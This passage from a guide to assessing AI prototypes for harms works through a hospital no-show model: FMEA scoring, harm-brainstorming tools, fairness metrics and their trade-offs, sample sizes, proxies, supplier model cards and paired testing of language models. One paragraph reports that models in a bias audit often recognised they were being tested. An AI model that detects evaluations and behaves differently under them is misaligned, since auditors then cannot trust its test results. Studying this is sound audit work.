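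FMEA can miss ethical harms that occur when nothing has failed. The schedule in Samorani and colleagues' study, for example, caused harm while working as its designers intended. Raji and colleagues partly close this gap by counting a breach of the organisation's own ethical principles, such as non-discrimination, as a failure. This works only if the principles are specific enough for somebody to notice the breach. Raji and colleagues also recommend adding open "what if" questions, because assessments based on risk alone can miss social and ethical stakes.

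### Why multiplying scores misleads

Engineers often rank the results of an FMEA by scoring each failure from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores:

priority = severity × likelihood

Many versions multiply by a third score, for how hard the failure is to detect. With a new prototype, most of the scores are guesses, so the result is less objective than it looks.

Suppose the hospital's reviewers score a needless reminder call 2 for severity and 9 for likelihood, so its priority is 18. They score a call that reveals a patient's visit to an HIV clinic 9 for severity and 2 for likelihood, which also makes 18. Few people would consider these equally urgent. If one reviewer then changes the second likelihood from 2 to 3 without new evidence, the priority rises to 27. Multiplying the scores also assumes that a severity of 8 is twice as bad as a 4, which isn't necessarily true. The formula that Lavin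 and colleagues use at Level 4, probability of failure times value, has the same problem when the probability is a guess.

Raji and colleagues combine likelihood and severity into three bands, "high", "mid" and "low". They estimate likelihood from how often a failure occurs during testing, which is better than guessing, but the bands can still hide a rare disaster. It seems safer to keep likelihood and severity in separate columns, as in the table above, and to require a safeguard for anything both severe and irreversible, however unlikely. Reviewers should also be free to write "unknown", because no test of a prototype can measure the chance that a future manager will misuse it.

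### Can tools help reviewers foresee more?

Several research groups have built tools to help people think of harms. Two early ones used language models. AHA! generated examples of harms for an impact assessment, and Farsight drew a tree of affected people and risks for somebody developing a prompt. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) found that these and six other tools all supported individuals and overlooked how teams work together.

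They therefore built an assistant for teams, based on the model GPT-4.1, and refined it in five workshops with 28 people. The first version offered ideas every few minutes without being asked, which participants found intrusive. The final version gave hints on request, grouped the team's ideas and looked up real incidents.

Govers and colleagues then ran ten more workshops with 54 people in the summer of 2025. Six teams considered a chatbot companion and four considered a system for allocating kidney transplants. Half the teams in each group had the assistant. People with legal or AI engineering backgrounds rated the results.

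| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Average plausibility of risks (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Average severity of risks (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Safeguards listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

The chatbot teams with AI did better on both ratings, by a modest but statistically significant margin. For kidneys, the differences in these ratings were not significant, although the teams with AI listed twice as many safeguards. Newer models may do better on specialised medical uses. With only ten teams, one unusually productive group could account for much of any difference.

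The study also found that the risks people thought of were more systemic and long-term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could do. One participant said that teams became less critical of the AI's suggestions when they were short of time. So it makes sense for reviewers to write their own list before asking the AI what they have missed.

In the chatbot workshops, people who used the assistant felt less anxious and were more willing to recommend the chatbot to friends or family. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement. I am less sure, because the chatbot was no safer than before. A reviewer reassured by a long list of safeguards may approve something they should have questioned.

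Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tried a more structured approach, in which people link harms to specific flaws in a system. They wrote short scenarios about disease diagnosis and hiring. Each scenario contained one of five kinds of bias, such as unrepresentative training data, and took the point of view of a patient or applicant, a marginalised group, a developer or an organisation. After an hour's lecture, 251 students from two European universities, mostly in computer science, each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

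People expected the same kind of bias to cause different harms in different settings. They most often chose damage to health and well-being for patients (47% to 80% of people, depending on the bias) and lost opportunities for job applicants. This supports assessing a prototype for a particular use, because a general list of biases would not show the difference.

The statistical evidence from Tantalaki and colleagues is limited, with only about 16 responses per scenario. They tested eight combinations of field and role to see whether the harms students chose varied with the type of bias, and found strong evidence that they did for only one, marginalised patient groups (p = 0.001). Some students also chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence. Most importantly, the study measured what students expected, not what patients or recruiters had experienced.

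*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a less formal option for designers, with 24 cards that pair human values with possible harms, a library of eight things AI can do (such as "forecast" or "detect"), and a map for laying out conflicts between values. A designer can put a card for one value next to a card for a harm and ask what the hospital would have to give up. The researchers deliberately kept AI out of the reflection.

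Thirty designers tried a web version of the cards and answered a survey. They liked the content but found a separate website awkward to use in their normal work, so Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues moved the cards into a common design program and studied 12 designers using them. The designers found the toolkit clear and said it helped them anticipate harms. This is a reasonable test of whether people will use the cards, but self-reports can't measure how many harms the designers would have missed without them.

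None of the three studies followed a real product to check whether the predicted harms occurred, or whether unpredicted ones did. The tools can probably help a team produce a longer list of possible harms, but it is unclear how much of the eventual harm would be on it.

### Harms that a prototype cannot reveal

Some harms arise when people later use a model for a different purpose. The hospital could approve the model for reminder calls, and two years later a manager short of money could use the same scores to double-book appointments. Raji and colleagues point out that researchers have found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and web journalism. They want developers to anticipate foreseeable misuse, but a team cannot list every future use.

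Other harms appear only at scale. If one clinic's model double-books high-risk patients, a patient who is tired of waiting may be able to go elsewhere, but that won't help if every clinic in the city adopts the same model. Shelby and colleagues note that people often feel societal harms indirectly and further downstream, with no single incident to point to. Tantalaki and colleagues left societal harms out of their study because they were too diffuse to trace to particular design decisions.

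Even a large test can easily miss rare harms. If a harm never occurs in 5,000 representative test cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a hospital with 100,000 appointments a year, that would be about 60 patients a year.

A prototype that runs on past records also cannot show how people will react to it. Shanklin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which patients who have bad experiences find it harder or less appealing to seek care again. Their absences then enter the records, and a model retrained on those records would rate these patients as even higher risks. The historical data contains none of these effects because the hospital collected it before the model affected anyone.

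Reviewers can address some of these limits by recording exactly which use they assessed. If the hospital's approval covers only reminder calls at one clinic, using the prototype for double-booking or at a second clinic requires a new harm table.

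## How is a prototype tested for discriminatory effects?

Before anyone acts on the model's output, the hospital can measure whether the model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another, which is one of the harms in its table. The team runs the prototype on past appointments not used for training and compares the predictions with what happened, separately for each group. This works for any model that sorts people into flagged and not flagged, but models that generate text need other tests.

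### From counts to rates

Suppose the test covers 1,000 patients with one appointment each, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The hospital's numbers are invented. Each patient either attended or missed the appointment, and the model either flagged them or did not, so there are four counts per group. A table of these counts is called a confusion matrix.

| | A, flagged | A, not flagged | B, flagged | B, not flagged |
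|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the visit | 54 | 36 | 15 | 10 |
| Attended | 81 | 729 | 12 | 63 |

A false positive is a patient whom the model flagged but who came. Group A has 81 false positives and group B has 12, but how the groups compare depends on what the team divides these counts by.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B | Who might complain about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | missed ÷ everyone | 10% | 25% | Nobody; it describes the group, not the model |
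| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 15% | 27% | Members of a group that the model singles out |
| False positive rate (FPR) | wrongly flagged ÷ attended | 10% | 16% | Patients who keep their appointments |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 9% | 12% | A community that bears more of the mistakes |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 60% | 44% | Patients whom the model has flagged |
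| True positive rate (TPR) | correctly flagged ÷ missed | 60% | 60% | Patients who forget and would have wanted a call |

A patient in group B who kept her appointment can correctly object that the model was more likely to flag her than a similar patient in group A. A flagged patient in group A can also correctly object that 60% of the flags in his group were wrong, compared with 44% in group B.

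Calibration concerns the model's estimated probabilities, before anyone turns them into flags. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients with a score of 30% miss their visit in each group. If only 20% of those patients in group B miss it, the score exaggerates their risk. Calibration also matters to staff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if the same score corresponds to different risks in two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat their members differently.

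The most important measure depends on the intervention. For double-booking, it is the false positive rate. False positives do little harm with reminder calls, so the team should look first at the true positive rate, which is the same in both groups here.

### The four-fifths ratio

Many fairness toolkits include a simpler test that compares only selection rates. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, regulators generally treat the difference as a sign of adverse impact. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) works through a case where the ratio of the two rates is 6 to 58, or about 0.10, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

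The ratio assumes that being selected is good, as it is for a job applicant. At the hospital, whether being flagged is good depends on the intervention. If flagged patients get a helpful call, the ratio is 15% ÷ 27% = 0.56, and group A fails the test. If they are double-booked instead, the good outcome is not being flagged, so the ratio for the same model and patients is 73% ÷ 85% = 0.86, and group B passes. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) show that swapping "yes" for "no" in the formula generally changes the result, and they criticise computer scientists for turning a rule of thumb from employment into a general measure of discrimination.

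The ratio also does not account for sample size. Six more flagged patients in group B would lower it from 0.86 to 0.79, below the threshold. The Guidelines make an exception for small numbers, but software versions tend to omit it, and Watkins and colleagues report that American courts give more weight to significance tests. The rule's official standing is also weakening. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. A team can still use the ratio as a quick screen, but a pass means little because the ratio does not measure errors.

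### Why the measures cannot all match

When base rates differ between groups, the team can almost never equalise the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the true positive rate all at once, because the false discovery rate is determined by the other two rates and the base rate.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who miss their visit is pN, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is FDR/(1 − FDR), so

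wrong flags = [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR × pN

The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who attend:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR

For group A this gives 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 10%, and for group B 0.333 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 16%, as in the table. If the team equalises any two of the false positive, false discovery and true positive rates, the third will differ between the groups. With a false discovery rate and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, group B's false positive rate would be 0.333 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 30%, three times group A's. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false discovery rate of 60% in both groups, the model can identify only 20% of the missed visits in group B.

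*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives an equivalent formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The company replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings on records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Under the formula, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants if the other two measures in the formula were equal for both groups.

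Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. A method can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to all three only when the data comes close to one of these cases.

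The formula also allows less impressive exceptions. A model that never wrongly flags anybody can match on all three error measures even if it misses some true cases, and so can a model that catches nobody. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* tested a model of injury risk and found differences between girls and boys of less than 0.1 percentage points on several fairness measures. But the model had identified no high-risk athletes of either sex, and the researchers rightly refused to call it fair. Reviewers should therefore ask for the rates as well as the gaps between them.

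The impossibility result means that somebody has to choose which measure to protect, and should do so before seeing the results. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, warn that auditors could otherwise pick the measure that suits them, and recommend that auditors report every measure they tested. The impossibility result does not show that every gap is acceptable, because a gap can be larger than the base rates require, and the base rates may themselves reflect past unfairness.

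### How large must the test be?

The model wrongly flagged 16% of attending patients in group B and 10% in group A, a gap of 6 percentage points. Because group B contributes only 75 attending patients, chance could account for much of this. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.10 × 0.90/810 + 0.16 × 0.84/75) ≈ 0.044

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8.5 points either way. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −2.5 to 14.5 points. It includes zero, so by the usual convention the difference is not statistically significant.

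A developer might report this as "no significant difference between groups" and move on. But the same interval includes a gap of 14 points, which would be serious. The test also had little chance of finding a problem. If the true gap is 6 points, a test with these numbers would detect it only about 28% of the time. Statisticians usually plan for 80%, which they call the power of the test. For two groups of equal size, the required number of attending patients in each is roughly

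(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84)/0.06² ≈ 490

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the power of 80%. If the hospital keeps its present mix of patients, the large size of group A slightly reduces the number needed from group B, to about 310 attending patients. The test would still need roughly 4,150 patients in total, four times as many as the present test. These should be different people, because repeat visits by one patient add less information than visits by several.

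To support a claim of fairness, the team needs an equivalence test. It first chooses the largest gap it would tolerate, for example 5 points in either direction, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin, which the hospital's does not. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* proposes that investigators set the margin and calculate the power beforehand, since they often report results by subgroup without checking whether the sample can distinguish bias from noise. Even if both groups truly had a false positive rate of 10%, the hospital would need about 620 attending patients in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

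Small groups are common in published tests too. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models, reports that all 78 subgroups in its benchmark had fewer than the 8,000 patients it gives as the minimum for detecting a 5-point gap. That threshold is doubtful, because the paper's table shows a power of 73% at 8,000 patients, not 80%, and lists gaps as small as 1.6 points as detectable with that many patients. But the groups are small by almost any standard, with a median of 308 patients.

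Borderline verdicts can also depend on details that have nothing to do with fairness. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) re-ran fairness audits with the same models and data but different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The 95% interval included the pass mark for 17 of the 60 pass-or-fail verdicts. Six of those 17 verdicts changed, and none of the other 43 did. Equivalence verdicts, however, changed in both groups. Similarly, when Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 different ways, a fixed 10-point threshold indicated unfairness for one small group in about half of the splits.

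Choosing a better test can recover some statistical power. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), one test still had high power when the minority made up 20% of the sample, while another had low power whatever the minority's share. Ferrara and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method when any count is below 30, as with the 27 flagged patients in group B. The method combines the counts with a weak starting assumption to produce a range of plausible gaps, which represents the uncertainty more accurately but does not remove it.

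*Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* reports no significant differences between demographic groups, but statistical power for the smallest groups, some with fewer than 40 people, was only 58% to 65%. The researchers therefore rightly did not claim to have ruled out disparities in those groups.

### Who has to prove what?

Reviewers need a default assumption when a test is inconclusive, and *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two. An "optimist" presumes that the model is fair until the data shows otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data shows that it performs well enough for every group. Both compare the model's performance for each group with a minimum standard rather than requiring equal results across groups.

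Suppose the hospital requires the model to leave at least 85% of attending patients unflagged. The observed figure for group B is 84%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%, given the allowance for chance that Himmelreich and colleagues use. The optimist approves the model because 91% is above the standard, while the pessimist rejects it because 77% is below. Group A passes under both approaches because its whole range, 88% to 92%, is above the standard.

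The optimist's rule gives teams an incentive to run small tests, since a team that collects little data will rarely find anything wrong. The pessimist's rule encourages teams to collect more data, but it can block a useful model just because a group is small. It seems sensible to use the pessimist's rule for double-booking and the optimist's rule for reminder calls.

### Intersecting groups

A model can be fair on average to women and to group B but unfair to women in group B. Checking such combinations soon leaves few people in each subgroup. If the hospital divides its 75 attending patients from group B by sex and three age bands, each of the six subgroups has about 12 people, and one extra false positive raises a subgroup's false positive rate by about 8 percentage points. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that combining three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds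 and twelve nationalities produces 2,592 subgroups.

Some groups will be too small to test, a range Ferrara and colleagues call the "no-power" zone. They calculate that when a model gives 90% of people an unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members before even a 100% unfavourable rate is statistically significant. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. A team that runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result even if there are no real differences.

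One proposed solution multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that small groups with noisy results count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. If the weighted gap may be as large as 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, however badly the model performs for it.

A more practical approach is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on the harms that the reviewers foresaw, and collect enough records for each. Meeting an overall sample size target doesn't ensure this. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model for acute kidney injury, for which standard software calculates a minimum of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. If the data already exists,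 the team can instead calculate how precise its estimates for each group could be, an option that *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) includes. The team can then tell reviewers before the test which groups it won't be able to draw conclusions about.

### When the labels are biased

All these error rates are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. Suppose receptionists at one clinic record patients who arrive late as having missed their visit, and 5 of the 25 "missed" visits in group B are really late arrivals. The model has learned the same pattern and flags 4 of the 5, which the table counts as correct predictions. After correction, group B has 80 attending patients, of whom the model wrongly flagged 16. Its false positive rate is therefore 20% rather than 16%, so the biased labels made the gap between the groups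 look 4 percentage points smaller than it was.

To check whether the labels are less accurate for some groups, the team needs to compare a random sample of records from each group with a second source, such as door or check-in logs. Calculations on the labels alone cannot reveal these errors. Some outcomes have no good second source. The COMPAS studies, for example, had to use new arrests as a substitute for new crimes, and arrests also depend on where the police patrol. In such a case, reviewers should describe the model as predicting arrests and judge the intervention on that basis.

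### Testing for proxies

The team has to check for proxies for ethnicity even without an ethnicity column, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies even to methods that don't use group membership as an input. A simple check is to train a second model to predict ethnicity from the prototype's inputs. The team should judge this model by how often it gives a random patient from group B a higher "group B" score than a random patient from group A. A result near 50% is no better than chance, and one near 100% means that the inputs nearly reveal ethnicity. Accuracy is a worse measure because guessing "group A" every time would be right for 90% of patients.

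A high result shows that the information is available, but not that the prototype uses it. To find out, the team can remove a suspected proxy such as postcode, retrain the prototype and recalculate the error rates for each group. If the gap between groups shrinks, postcode was contributing to it. If the gap stays the same, either postcode had little influence or other variables carry the same information, so the team may also want to remove related variables together.

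A proxy may also have a legitimate use. Postcode reflects ethnicity in many cities, but it also reflects the length of the bus journey to the hospital. The team could replace it with travel time and check whether the predictions stay as accurate. If they do, the hospital can keep the useful information and drop much of the other information postcode carries.

### When demographic data is missing

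These tests require patients' ethnicity, but the records are often incomplete. In the kidney dataset, for instance, ethnicity was unknown for 11% of patients. Leaving these patients out is risky because they may differ from the rest.

The team can at least calculate how much the missing ethnicity data could matter. Suppose the hospital has another 20 attending patients of unknown ethnicity, and the model wrongly flagged 4 of them. If those 4 all belong to group B and the other 16 to group A, group B's false positive rate is 16 of 79, or 20%. If the 4 belong to group A and the 16 to group B, the rate is 12 of 91, or 13%. The difference between the groups could then be from about 3 to 10 percentage points, before allowing for chance.

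If the hospital has no ethnicity data, it can ask a sample of patients to provide it voluntarily and keep the answers separate from the booking system. Some organisations guess ethnicity from names and addresses instead. This is cheaper, but wrong guesses may follow the same patterns as the model's errors, which can hide a real gap between groups or create a false one. If the team does neither, the model remains untested for ethnic discrimination.

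Public data for checking a prototype's test results may become scarcer, at least for hiring models in the United States. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission proposed to abolish the reports in which employers break down their workforce by sex, race and ethnicity (EEOC, 2026). According to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026), companies with at least 100 employees have had to file these reports since 1966. The proposal would not stop companies from testing their own models.

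### Comparison with the present process

A gap of 6 points is easier to accept if the receptionists who now choose which slots to double-book produce a larger one. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their impossibility result applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms, so the hospital cannot expect its staff to satisfy every measure either. If the receptionists would have double-booked 9% of the attending patients in group A and 23% in group B, their gap would be about 14 points, and the model would be an improvement on this measure. But the difference in group B is between 17 patients and 12, so this comparison is uncertain too.

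The right comparison is with what the hospital does now. If it double-books nobody and sends everyone a text message, no one waits because of a wrong prediction. A model that makes some patients wait for that reason is still a step backwards, even if it does so less unfairly than a receptionist would.

Past records can also make staff predictions look less accurate than they were. If a receptionist rang a patient she expected to forget his appointment, and he came because of the call, the records show an attended visit, so her prediction looks like a false positive. To avoid this, the hospital can run the model silently for a few weeks. Receptionists record their own predictions without seeing the model's, nobody acts on either, and the team compares both with actual attendance.

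## What changes when the prototype runs on someone else's model?

The tests so far suit a model that the hospital trained on its own records, but many prototypes use another organisation's pretrained model. Suppose the hospital builds a second prototype on a supplier's language model. The model takes patients' messages about their appointments, outputs "call" or "don't call", and writes a short note on each patient for the booking staff.

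The hospital didn't collect the supplier's training text and usually can't inspect it, so nobody on the team can answer the usual questions about consent or missing groups. Any flaws in the data still come with the model. For example, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research showing that filters for training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. If the hospital's patients write in this dialect, the prototype may serve them worse for reasons the hospital can't find in its own records. The supplier may also replace the model between the review and the launch.

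### What suppliers disclose

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training, uses and test results. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages but covers the sources of the training data in one paragraph. The data is a "proprietary mix" of public web content, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic describes its web crawler and some filtering but doesn't name any datasets.

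The card is still useful to a reviewer. It warns that output quality varies by language, which matters if patients write in several languages. It also gives results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test that asks, for example, which of two book club organisers, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered "unknown" every time the text didn't contain the answer. When the text did, the model was right 89.9% of the time, and its errors leaned very slightly away from stereotypes.

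Anthropic ran this benchmark without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every request. The hospital's prototype would have one, and it can make a large difference. In extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time on Anthropic's website, which has one. A hospital that builds on the model does not automatically get the website's instructions.

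Reviewers also need to know which product the team is using, because two products can share an underlying model but have different safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. Suppliers revise their model cards, so reviewers should save a dated copy of the card. Two days after releasing the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic changed that model's card, including the description of some safeguards.

In the European Union, suppliers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of data only in broad ranges, such as "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text (a token is a word or part of one). It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and states that OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. It does not identify the private datasets, and it lists the websites OpenAI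 crawled only by type, such as "legal and government resources".

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page grades these summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Fable 5.1's got a C and a D+. The developer Pleias earned an A+ on both for two of its models, so fuller disclosure is possible. The lab found 80 summaries but none for 46 other models that it thinks need one. As with scored datasheets, a high grade is not evidence of consent.

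Reviewers can ask the supplier for the missing details and record "unknown" if the supplier doesn't answer. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for combining disclosure from suppliers with tests of the system under different design choices and inputs. The hospital can run these tests without the supplier's help.

### Paired testing, step by step

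Paired testing checks whether a model treats two people differently when only one detail about them differs. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 by sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. At the hospital, it would work like this:

1. Take a sample of realistic messages and remove the real patients' details.
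2. Make copies of each message that differ only in a name, a pronoun or the dialect. Use several names for each group, because a name can also suggest social class.
3. Run every copy through the whole prototype, with its real prompt, and repeat each one several times. Answers can vary between identical requests even at the setting meant to prevent this.
4. Count the pairs in which one copy gets "call" and the other gets "don't call".
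5. Compare the wording of the notes, both between names and between repeats of the same name.
6. Plant a known bias in some of the results and check that the analysis finds it.

If the model takes photographs as input, the team can edit only the face in each one. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this with 480 images covering six occupations and ten combinations of race and gender. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that existing fairness toolkits take labelled records from a real population and do not generate pairs, so the team will probably have to write some code to do that.

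The calculation in step 4 is simple. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave language models 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in name, and asked whether to invite each one to a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-named applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

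The other 94% of pairs got matching answers and do not affect the gap. To see whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of mismatch:

(|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

### What recent tests found

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that favoured White names. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 in favour of Black names, and then to nearly zero in a 2026 model. Only one of the models tested dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence of a trend across the industry. But it does show that a test result for one version may not hold for the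 next, and that even the direction of the gap can change.

More recent models did well in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Black applicants were rated about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction. The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as race, since those listed first ranked about 0.11 places higher.

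The analysis behind this result can miss small disparities. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in the triage rankings, they measured it as 0.48, but they could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The test could also have missed ranking gaps of up to 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage.

The models also often detected that they were being tested. When four candidates in a ranking had identical files apart from their names, the models tied them every time and, when asked, usually described the request as a fairness or bias test. The researchers had to mix applications of different quality to get informative rankings. If the hospital's prototype ranks patients, the hospital should also test it with messages that differ in more than the patient's name, and give each group the same mix. In one of the researchers' checks, Black names appeared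 to score 0.32 points lower after a change of wording, but only because the groups had received different applications. After the researchers corrected for this, the effect was 0.01 points.

Names are also a weak signal, and studies that used stronger signals have found larger differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social descriptions. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for patients described as belonging to LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other patients. Clinical guidelines did not justify the differences. The hospital should therefore check whether its prototype also receives social details from patients' records.

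Dialect may matter most for the hospital, because its patients write their own messages. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with Standard American English versions with the same meaning. They had three models rate the tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, five times each. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the gap grew when the two versions appeared side by side. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) also reports more negative housing-related descriptions for African American English across ten models. These results don't show how often a model would deny someone a call, but they are a good reason not to test with names alone.

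### Why the wording matters

A model can give the same answer for two people and still describe them differently. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million résumé summaries from four models, changing only the applicant's name. The factual sentences hardly changed, but the final sentence, which assessed how well the applicant suited the job, sometimes did. For one chief executive applicant, the summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and experience of "staff management" under a Black man's.

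The researchers then had two language models score the applicants from 1 to 10, and counted how often a change of name moved a score across a pass mark of 6. This happened for 8.8% and 10.2% of pairs when the models saw only the summary's final sentence, 4.4% for both when they saw the full summary, and 5.6% and 2.9% when they read the résumé itself. The full summaries were not clearly worse than the résumés, but a recruiter who reads only the last line may be taking a bigger risk. The hospital's booking staff could also read only the last line of the model's notes.

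With the final sentence alone, no group consistently gained or lost, so comparing group averages would have missed the problem. Much of the problem was general instability. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the tone sharply, running the same name again also changed it sharply. The hospital therefore needs the repeats in step 3, which can also reveal unreliable cases without any data on ethnicity.

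### Can a general benchmark replace these tests?

Choosing the model with the best published bias score would take much less work, but a good score is weak evidence that the hospital's prototype is fair. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that using common benchmarks to choose the least biased model worked no better than chance when bias was judged in more realistic tasks. Results from different realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. A benchmark can still give early warning of a bad model.

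The test therefore has to use the prototype's own prompt, the kind of documents it will receive, and the decision that staff will make. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a model given a short prompt recommended different mortgage interest rates by race in 51% of cases, and a fuller prompt generally reduced the gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran, however, found no effect from two paraphrases of their hiring instructions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that bias varied with the model and the clinical task. A gap between groups would also matter more for double-booking than for reminder calls, as with the hospital's first prototype.

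### When the model changes

Suppliers regularly retire models. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it can withdraw previews after about two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that the original GPT-5 versions would shut down on 11 December, and it recommends GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.6 Terra is one of the 46 models for which the AI Accountability Lab could not find a training data summary, so a team that switches to it may know even less about the training data.

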